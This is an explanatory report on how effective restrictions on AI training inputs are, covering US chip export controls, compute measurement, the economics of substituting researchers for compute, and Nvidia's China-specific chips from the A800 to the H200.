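# The effectiveness of restricting chips, capital and other inputs to AI training

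## What is being restricted and how computing power is counted

An input restriction limits what goes into making an AI system (chips, capital, electricity, computation) instead of what the system does. The best-documented case is the United States' export controls, which since October 2022 have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Governments could also restrict investment, power supply or training itself, and some proposals would legally cap the computation used in a single training run.

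Training is the stage in which a developer runs data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report, an assessment written with experts from over 30 countries, that performance tends to improve by a predictable amount when developers put ten times more computation into training. They add that this is an observed pattern and could break down at larger scales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* database that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips behind the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Because chips are physical goods, a government can block their shipment far more easily than it can stop ideas from spreading.

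### From chipmaking machine to training run

The chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. A factory can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting one complex pattern into several simpler exposures. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, well beyond what experts had expected. The restriction at this link is a ban on exporting the machines.

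With such machines a factory makes the processor, the part that does the arithmetic. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. Packaging then joins the two into a finished chip. Governments can forbid factories to make advanced processors for certain customers, and they can separately ban the export of HBM. A country with plenty of processors but little HBM would still have few useful chips. Memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's parts, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

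Rules on finished chips usually set a performance threshold above which a seller needs a licence. Buyers then install the chips by the thousand in data centres, where customers abroad can rent computing power without any chip crossing a border. Limits on remote access address this kind of rental. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so a government could also slow construction by blocking foreign investment or lending.

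A government could also restrict electricity through grid connections or quotas. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, though they think American power supply will probably not hold back training before the end of the decade. Finally, a government could restrict the training run itself with a training-compute cap, a legal maximum on the number of operations in one run, whatever chips the developer uses.

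Limits early in the supply chain act slowly. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so a ban on chipmaking machines may have little effect at first and a large one later. A ban on finished chips cuts deliveries at once but leaves installed chips running. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimates that developers have used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. Older chips still lose importance quickly, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI computing capacity even if no chip ever wore out.

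### FLOP, chips and the length of a run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second and depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. A chip does more operations per second with 8 bits than with 16, but usually with more rounding error.

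Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits per operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 times 16, or roughly 16,000.

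How long would 10,000 H100s need for a run of 10^26 FLOP? No cluster reaches its peak speed in practice, because chips wait for data and for each other. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. Taking 30%:

- Speed of the cluster: 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.30 ≈ 2.97 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
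- Time: 10^26 ÷ (2.97 × 10^18) ≈ 3.4 × 10^7 seconds, or about 390 days.

At 15% utilisation the same run takes 780 days. If the developer trains in 8-bit numbers, for which Denain and Wu put the peak at 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the run takes about 255 days at 30% utilisation. The 390-day run uses about 94 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million to $280 million at their assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

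Developers would rather not wait 390 days, and Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic. Finishing in 90 days at the same utilisation would take about 43,000 H100s. A chip shortage therefore does not necessarily rule out a run of a given size, but it makes the run slower, and the developer has to decide whether a late model is worth having.

A run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer exceptional. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass that mark was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 10,000 H100s in the example would need more than five years to complete it.

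### How fast training compute grows, and what a run costs

*Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, and the two multiply to roughly five.

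The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold. Those runs have grown partly by lasting longer and partly by using a larger share of the available chips, and neither can continue indefinitely. If a restricted developer's stock of chips stops growing, a run that matches the frontier will take five times as long after one year and 25 times as long after two, assuming the trend holds.

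Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. The final run is only a small part of what developers spend on computing, however. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development, and that the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12% and 23%. These estimates have wide margins of error and cover only three companies, but the pattern affects how different restrictions work. A cap on training runs limits the final run, whereas a shortage of chips also limits the experiments before it and the service to customers after it.

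### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100e measures only how much arithmetic a chip can do. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy because it omits memory, the connections between chips, and software. These omissions matter most for inference, the running of a model after training. To produce each piece of an answer, a chip must fetch billions of stored values and do only a little arithmetic on each, so memory speed usually limits how fast it can run the model. Training is more often limited by arithmetic speed.

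A count of operations misses differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, so both count as one H100e, but the H200 has six stacks of newer HBM where the H100 has five, and it runs models faster. A chip can also score low and still be good at inference. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the US threshold, has only about a sixth of the H200's processing power, but Nvidia cut its memory far less. *Ban the H20* (Somala, 2025) argued that limits aimed at training had therefore left China's capacity to run models largely unrestricted. The count can also overrate a chip. It treats the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, as equal to the H100 because the two roughly match in arithmetic, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the H800 had slower connections to other chips.

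Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes a replacement index for this purpose that includes memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. One weakness of the index is that it leaves out software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, a Blackwell chip delivered about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press account of the work.

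Connections between chips matter more as clusters grow. In a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, data moves between the chips and their own memory at a combined 64 terabytes per second, but between chips at only 14.4. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, imagines two countries with 2 million H100 equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, many of them recent and closely linked, and the other has some 7 million, most of them old or weak. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first can train the next generation of frontier models and that more chips will not help the second. The claim that more chips will not help seems too strong as a general rule. IFP calculates that clusters of H200s could match clusters of newer Blackwell chips in training, at a higher cost, so the disadvantage depends on how weak the chips are and how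 well they connect.

### Three meanings of "effective"

People who argue about whether chip controls work often have different questions in mind. CSIS blames the lack of defined measures of success for the way commentators have "alternately hailed" and "vilified" the controls. A limit might be effective because the restricted country has less computing capacity than before, because it has less than it would have had without the limit, or because the gap to a rival has widened. Invented numbers show how these come apart:

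| Computing capacity | Before the limit | A year later, with the limit | A year later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted country | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Rival | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ratio | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The country's capacity has doubled, so the limit has failed if judged against the past. But the limit has removed a third of the capacity the country would otherwise have had, and it has widened the gap with the rival from four times to five. If the rival had built more slowly and reached only 600, the gap would have narrowed to three times, even though the limit removed just as much capacity. The gap can also widen when a limit has no effect, because the rival builds faster.

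China's AI computing capacity is growing. It was 788 exaflops, or 788 billion billion 16-bit operations per second, in June 2025, and Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a forecast of 2,782 exaflops by 2028. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. These figures don't show how much computing power China would have had without controls. Estimating that requires assumptions about how many chips Chinese firms would have bought and how many their own factories would have made.

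The size of the gap depends on what is counted. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 10%, based on customs records and domestic production. In May 2025, Epoch AI put China's share of the performance of the world's large clusters at 15%. CSIS objects to using national totals because it thinks China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. It says China could manage this for now, when keeping up takes on the order of 100,000 chips, but not once a single training run takes millions.

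The right measure of a restriction's effectiveness depends on its purpose. If a government wants to stay ahead of a rival, the measure is the gap between their computing power. If it wants to keep the rival from ever training a model of a certain size, the measure is the rival's absolute capacity, because a wide gap doesn't help once the rival has enough to train that model. For a worldwide cap on training runs, the measure is how much smaller the largest run is than the one developers would otherwise have trained.

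## When a restricted input can be replaced: the economics

How much a limit on chips slows a developer depends on what the developer can use instead. A laboratory short of compute can hire more researchers, choose its experiments more carefully, or buy larger numbers of slower chips. Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula for the output a firm gets from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard production function to AI research to find out whether AI systems could speed it up without extra hardware. Both that question and the effect of a chip shortage depend on how well skilled work can replace compute.

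### A production function for AI research

Economists call the formula the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is research effort, which drives improvements in algorithms.
- K is research compute, the computing power that a laboratory can spend on experiments.
- L is skilled labour, the work of researchers and engineers.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. At 0.5 the two inputs count equally.
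- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which sets how readily one input can replace the other. The exponent ρ (rho) is σ rewritten to keep the formula short.

σ is the percentage by which a cost-cutting firm raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The inputs are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ.

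Whitfill and Wu then assume that algorithms improve at a rate that depends on research effort and on how good the algorithms already are. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, so a 10% loss of research effort slows progress by 10% at most.

### What happens when compute halves

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and a laboratory starts with one unit of each, so F = 1. If a limit halves its compute, then to keep research effort at 1 it needs enough labour that L^ρ = 2 − 0.5^ρ.

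- With σ = 2.58, ρ is about 0.612 and 0.5^ρ is about 0.654. L^ρ must therefore be 1.346, which makes L about 1.6.
- With σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L, and L must be 2.
- With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and 0.5^ρ is 2. L^ρ would have to be zero, and no finite amount of labour achieves that.

In the last case, where the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited labour working with the original compute could at most double research effort. Halving the compute halves that maximum, to the starting level of effort. Ten times the labour gets the laboratory back to 95% of its old effort, and further hiring can add at most the remaining 5%.

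Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling of this kind on research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates several of these ceilings, giving compute and labour equal weight. At 0.7, an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, unlimited labour could make AI progress about six times as fast as now. At that elasticity, no amount of hiring could restore a laboratory's former pace if it lost more than about four-fifths of its compute.

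Most developers would not expand their budgets to keep research effort constant, so the table assumes that the laboratory keeps its total spending the same and moves the money it no longer spends on compute to labour, at unchanged wages.

| Elasticity | Labour needed to make up for halved compute | Research effort on the old budget, compute halved | Research effort on the old budget, compute cut to a tenth |
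|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.6 times | 95% | 79% |
| 1 | 2 times | 87% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 81% | 28% |
| 0.5 | no amount suffices | 75% | 19% |

The difference in elasticity between the top and bottom rows changes the result by 20 percentage points when the restricted input is halved, and by 60 points when it is cut to a tenth. Whether researchers can replace chips therefore matters much more in a severe and lasting shortage than in a mild one.

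The result also depends on the weight given to compute. When a firm chooses its inputs freely, that weight at the starting point equals compute's share of the research budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the weight on compute nearer two-thirds. With that weight, a laboratory with half the compute needs 2.4 times the labour at an elasticity of 2.58, four times at an elasticity of 1, and about 16 times at 0.7. An example with equal weights therefore probably understates the harm.

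The function also covers only research, but chips are needed to train the finished model as well. For training, Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so a developer with half the compute needs algorithms twice as efficient to produce an equally capable model. They warn that this assumption may be wrong, because there is evidence that algorithms improve faster at the largest scales, which a developer short of chips cannot reach.

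### The shadow price of a capped input

A developer that can buy freely keeps adding compute until the last dollar spent on it produces as much research as the last dollar spent on labour. A cap stops the developer before that point, so the shadow price of compute, which is what one more unit would be worth to the developer, is higher than the market price.

In the example, a unit of compute and a unit of labour cost the same before the limit. Once the limit halves the developer's compute and the developer spends the freed money on labour, it would give up 1.5 units of labour for one more unit of compute if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, 3 units if it is 1, and 9 units if it is 0.5.

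The gap between the shadow price and the market price is the value the developer loses on the next unit it cannot buy, so it measures the harm a limit does. It is also the reward for getting round the limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, a smuggler could buy compute abroad for one unit of labour and sell it for up to nine, and anything left after bribes, freight and the risk of arrest would be profit. Owners of data centres abroad could earn the same premium by renting out chips, and so could a domestic chipmaker whose chips nobody would buy in an open market.

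People will pay a lot to evade a limit that seriously constrains them. When officials report little smuggling, enforcement may be good, but the limit may also be so loose that no one needs to evade it. Each smuggled chip also makes the next one slightly less valuable, which reduces the incentive to smuggle more.

The shadow price has two limits as a measure. It depends on what the developer can pay, so a laboratory with little money may have a low shadow price and still be far behind. It also counts only the developer's loss. A government that restricts chips to keep a rival's army from using advanced AI may care little about the commercial value of the research it prevents.

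### Caps, thresholds and taxes

Different restrictions on chips can have quite different effects on the shadow price. A quantity cap limits the total computing capacity that a country or company may acquire. If the government can stop smuggling, it knows roughly how much compute the developer has, but not how high the shadow price will go.

A per-chip performance limit bans chips above a threshold but lets buyers order any number of weaker ones. Its effect depends on how much more it costs to get the same capacity from the weaker chips. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) describes a case where the difference was small. According to reported specifications, the B30A would have half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price, and IFP concluded that it would give buyers roughly equal capabilities. A threshold between the two would have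 done little to restrict buyers with enough money.

A quality limit also caps what smugglers can charge, because nobody will pay more for a banned chip than it costs to do the same work with legal ones. The cap disappears if the legal chips are so slow, or so poorly connected, that no number of them can do the job.

A tax raises the price of compute and lets developers decide how much to buy. The reward for evading it can't exceed the tax. The government does not know in advance how much less compute developers will buy. In the CES function, a 25% tax cuts the ratio of compute to labour by 11% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, by 20% if it is 1, and by 44% if it is 2.58. If labour is a good substitute for compute, a tax removes a lot of compute but slows research only a little. If it is a poor substitute, developers mostly pay the tax and carry on. The government collects the money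 in either case, whereas under a cap the premium goes to whoever manages to supply the chips.

A cap on the size of a single training run lets a developer move the chips it no longer needs for the final run into experiments. This gives it more compute than before for research into better algorithms, the natural substitute for a larger run.

### Capital deepening

Developers who face a limit on the quality of an input can respond with capital deepening, which means using more capital for each unit of another input or of output. With AI hardware, this mostly means spending more on chips, buildings and power for each unit of computing capacity.

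In a hypothetical example, a data centre with the best chips costs $100 million: $60 million for chips and $40 million for the building, network and power equipment. A restricted developer builds the same capacity with chips that are half as fast and cost half as much. It still spends $60 million on chips, but it needs twice as many, which raises the cost of the building, network and power equipment to $60 million. The developer therefore spends 20% more capital for the same capacity, and its researchers may notice no difference.

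Money and good chips have one elasticity of substitution, and researchers and compute have another. Economists more often use "capital deepening" to mean an increase in capital per worker, and by that measure a laboratory that replaces chips with researchers is doing the opposite. How far a developer can make up for worse chips by spending more depends on actual hardware costs, and a second limit, on investment or electricity, could prevent it.

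### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 firm-year observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a laboratory minimises its costs, its ratio of compute to labour should rise as wages rise relative to the price of compute. Their method relies on the definition of σ, the elasticity, as the strength of that response. They took headcounts from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips that each laboratory probably used.

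Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the laboratories bought much more of it per employee. This gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version of the model that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that laboratories learn most from experiments close in size to their largest AI models, which keep growing. The number of such experiments a laboratory can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add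 nothing without extra experiments.

Both results depend on a weak assumption about how much compute the laboratories spent on research each year, which no outsider knows. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The 10% share that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's final runs suggests a very different ratio, although the two figures may divide up the spending differently.

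An error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio drifted over time, because being wrong by the same factor throughout would change only the constant in the regression. The problem is worst for the near-frontier version, where a fixed ratio means that the number of experiments never changes, although the method relies on changes in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

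The higher figure is also sensitive to their choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. A value below 1 implies complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 for the data to settle the matter. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, which seems generous when one of them moves the figure below 1. The near-frontier estimate stays around zero or below in nearly every check.

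These numbers are also difficult to apply to export controls. The method uses a chip's rental price as the laboratory's cost of compute. If controls kept DeepSeek from renting or buying as much as it wanted, compute was worth more to DeepSeek than that price, and the regression should use this higher value, the shadow price. Most of the other observations come from American and British laboratories, whose supply was not restricted by any government. The data show how firms behave as compute gets cheaper and more plentiful, and firms may behave differently when governments restrict it.

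More recent work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs. They would like laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

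*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61 and equal weights, a laboratory would need about 3.6 times the labour to make up for losing half its compute. The value comes from an economic model of automation, not from measurements of AI research, and Tadepalli notes that such models base their values on substitution between capital and labour in the wider economy. The model also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments.

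### Reasons to expect more or less substitution

Forethought argues that estimates of the elasticity of substitution from the wider economy are too low for AI research, where it thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. One reason is that most studies measure what happens within a year or so of a change in inputs, before firms have reorganised. Studies over longer periods find higher elasticities. If the same holds for AI laboratories, a chip limit would do the most harm soon after it starts, and less as researchers learned to work with fewer chips.

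Another argument against an elasticity near zero is that algorithms kept improving at the usual pace over the past decade while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Forethought estimates that the number the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. The argument is not decisive, since the leading laboratories could have run as many of these experiments as before while everyone else ran fewer.

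Forethought also points out that the available studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and that applying them to changes of several orders of magnitude is reckless. This objection has less force for chip controls, because a cut by half is within the range of the evidence, though a tenfold gap is not.

AI systems that do research make it harder to replace chips with labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This work counts as labour in the production function, but in Tadepalli's model the amount of it equals the stock of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the models running on them, so a chip limit reduces both K and L. If AI systems did all of a laboratory's research, halving its chips would halve both inputs, and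 research effort would fall by half whatever the elasticity of substitution, until the laboratory found a way to get more work out of each chip.

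## How chip thresholds work and what sellers did about them

US export controls on finished chips set limits per chip, so designers have an incentive to build the best chip that stays under them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has changed the limits several times since October 2022. Nvidia responded to the first two versions by making new chips for China.

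### The formula

AI chips fall under entry 3A090 in the bureau's list of controlled goods. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

- MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third.
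- The 2 is there because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.
- Bit length is the size of the larger number going into the multiplication.

The H100 has a MacTOPS of 494.5 at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

The seller adds up the theoretical peak speed of every processing unit on the chip, even if real workloads run far slower, and multiplies the total by the bit length of the operations. This puts number formats on one scale, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both score 4,800. If the chip handles several formats, the highest score counts. The formula does not include memory. The entry controls HBM sold separately but exempts stacks already packaged with a processor.

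### October 2022: the A800 and H800

The bureau's first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both processing speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. The data threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the links between chips on its existing A100. It did this by blowing fuses on the chip, which left the processing power unchanged, Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a House committee. Nvidia made the same kind of modification to the H100 to produce the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives link speeds of 400 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 300 for the H800.

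The H800 was still useful for training despite its slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models mostly on H800s and H20s, according to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*.

ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s, or about 62,000 H100e, in the two years before the rule. In the year after it, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, or about 155,000 H100e in total. They legally bought two and a half times as much computing power in that year as in the previous two. The rule did not stop Chinese firms from buying fast processors, though they might have bought even more without it, since demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in 2023.

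Former officials told Allen that people inside the government understood the problem by December 2022, but the bureau did not change the thresholds until October 2023. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The delay in changing the thresholds seems inconsistent with the bureau's earlier argument for acting quickly. When companies complained that the 2022 rule came with too little notice, the bureau replied that six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

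### October 2023: the H20

The second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. The bureau dropped the test of link speed and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Data-centre chips now need a licence for China in these cases:

| TPP | Performance density at which a licence is needed |
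|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| under 1,600 | none |

The density threshold stops sellers from getting around the TPP limit by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. The H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters and sold four small chips instead, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence. To pass, a chip has to be slow for its size, so its maker has to use more silicon for each unit of performance.

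The bureau also required licences for many more destinations, because it had found reason to worry about chips reaching China through other countries. It would presume approval for most of these destinations, but presume denial for China and for companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate.

An A100 or A800 has a TPP of about 5,000 and an H800 about 15,800, so the new rule blocked all three. Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H200 with about 15% of its arithmetic power. That implies a TPP of roughly 2,370, just below 2,400. The rule doesn't restrict chips below that threshold if their density is under 3.2. The H20's density is about 2.9 because its processor is as large as the H100's but delivers less than a sixth of the arithmetic.

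The H20 still has fast memory, which it reads at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. How much this matters depends on the workload.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 390 days on 10,000 H100s and about seven years on 10,000 H20s. To match the H100s' speed, a developer would need about 67,000 H20s, plus the servers, network and power for nearly seven times as many chips.

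When a chip runs a finished model, reading memory can take much longer than doing the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 70 billion stored values of 8 bits each, and the chip must read all of them to produce each piece of text. The H20 reads those 70 gigabytes in 17.5 milliseconds, and the H100 in about 21. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per value, takes the H20 only about half a millisecond, so its slow processor hardly matters.

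This advantage is smaller in real services. Operators answer many users at once, so each time the chip reads the model from memory, it does the arithmetic for several replies. Processing a long prompt also takes a lot of arithmetic. But the chip must also fetch each user's conversation from memory, and ChinaTalk judges that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for this work.

Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, equivalent to 224,000 H100s in processing power or about 1.8 million in memory speed. The first figure is more accurate for training and the second for producing answers, though the second is an upper estimate. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, sold about 32,500 of a similar chip, the MI308X.

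| Chip | What Nvidia cut | What it kept | Units sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | links between chips | the A100's arithmetic | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | links between chips | the H100's arithmetic | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | about 85% of the H200's arithmetic | most of its memory speed | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

These are estimates, though ChinaTalk has more confidence in them than in its figures for smuggled or rented computing. The H20 purchases averaged about 158,000 H100e a year over the 17 months between the second rule and April 2025, almost exactly the same rate as in the year of A800 and H800 sales. The 2023 rule therefore held China's legal imports of computing power flat while the rest of the world's purchases were growing fast.

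The two ways of counting also explain some of the disagreement about the H20. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank critical of the tighter rules, called the H20's specifications comparable to the H100's. The two chips do have comparable memory, but the H100 is nearly seven times as fast at arithmetic.

### 2025: a cap nobody enforced, and a ban that lasted three months

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The caps would have applied to about 120 countries, including India, Israel and Singapore. Close allies would have faced no cap, and sales to countries such as China would have stayed essentially banned. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule also covered where buyers could install the chips and how they had to secure them.

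Critics expected the capped countries to turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect, so the prediction went untested and sellers never had to adapt.

A less prominent change made that January did survive. Factories can't apply a threshold reliably if they don't know what they are making, and Huawei had bought more than two million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies, according to the Institute for Progress. Factories must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless figures from an approved designer show otherwise, or they can show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without HBM. A factory can estimate the count without trusting its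 customer by multiplying the transistor density of its process by the area of the chip.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any chip matching its memory bandwidth or interconnect speed, rather than chips above a total processing performance (TPP) threshold. This was the first time memory counted against a finished chip. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion as a result. *Ball game's over* (2026), a Brookings commentary, links the decision to DeepSeek's success that January, after which Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

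In July the department reversed itself and said it would grant licences for the H20, which President Trump called "obsolete". But Chinese officials, citing security concerns, told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it. Brookings writes that Nvidia sold none after the reversal, while VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results for the quarter to October 2025 gives H20 sales of about $50 million. Either amount is tiny compared with the $12 billion to $15 billion the chip earned in 2024.

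### January 2026: the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The bureau put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, though these chips still need a licence. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X.

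The H200 was the first AI chip since 2022 that Nvidia did not have to weaken for sale in China. It has over six times the processing power of the H20, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that it has nine times more than the ordinary thresholds allow. Trump declined to approve the B30A, Nvidia's China version of its newer Blackwell chips.

The bureau moved the restriction from the design of the chip to the conditions of sale. An exporter must show that its shipments of a product to China, measured in total TPP, are no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. It must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China and several other countries. A laboratory in the United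 States then tests a sample from each shipment.

That test takes place in the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and direct shipments from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips first, which triggers the tariff. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the volume limit would still let China buy just under a million H200s. That would be more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

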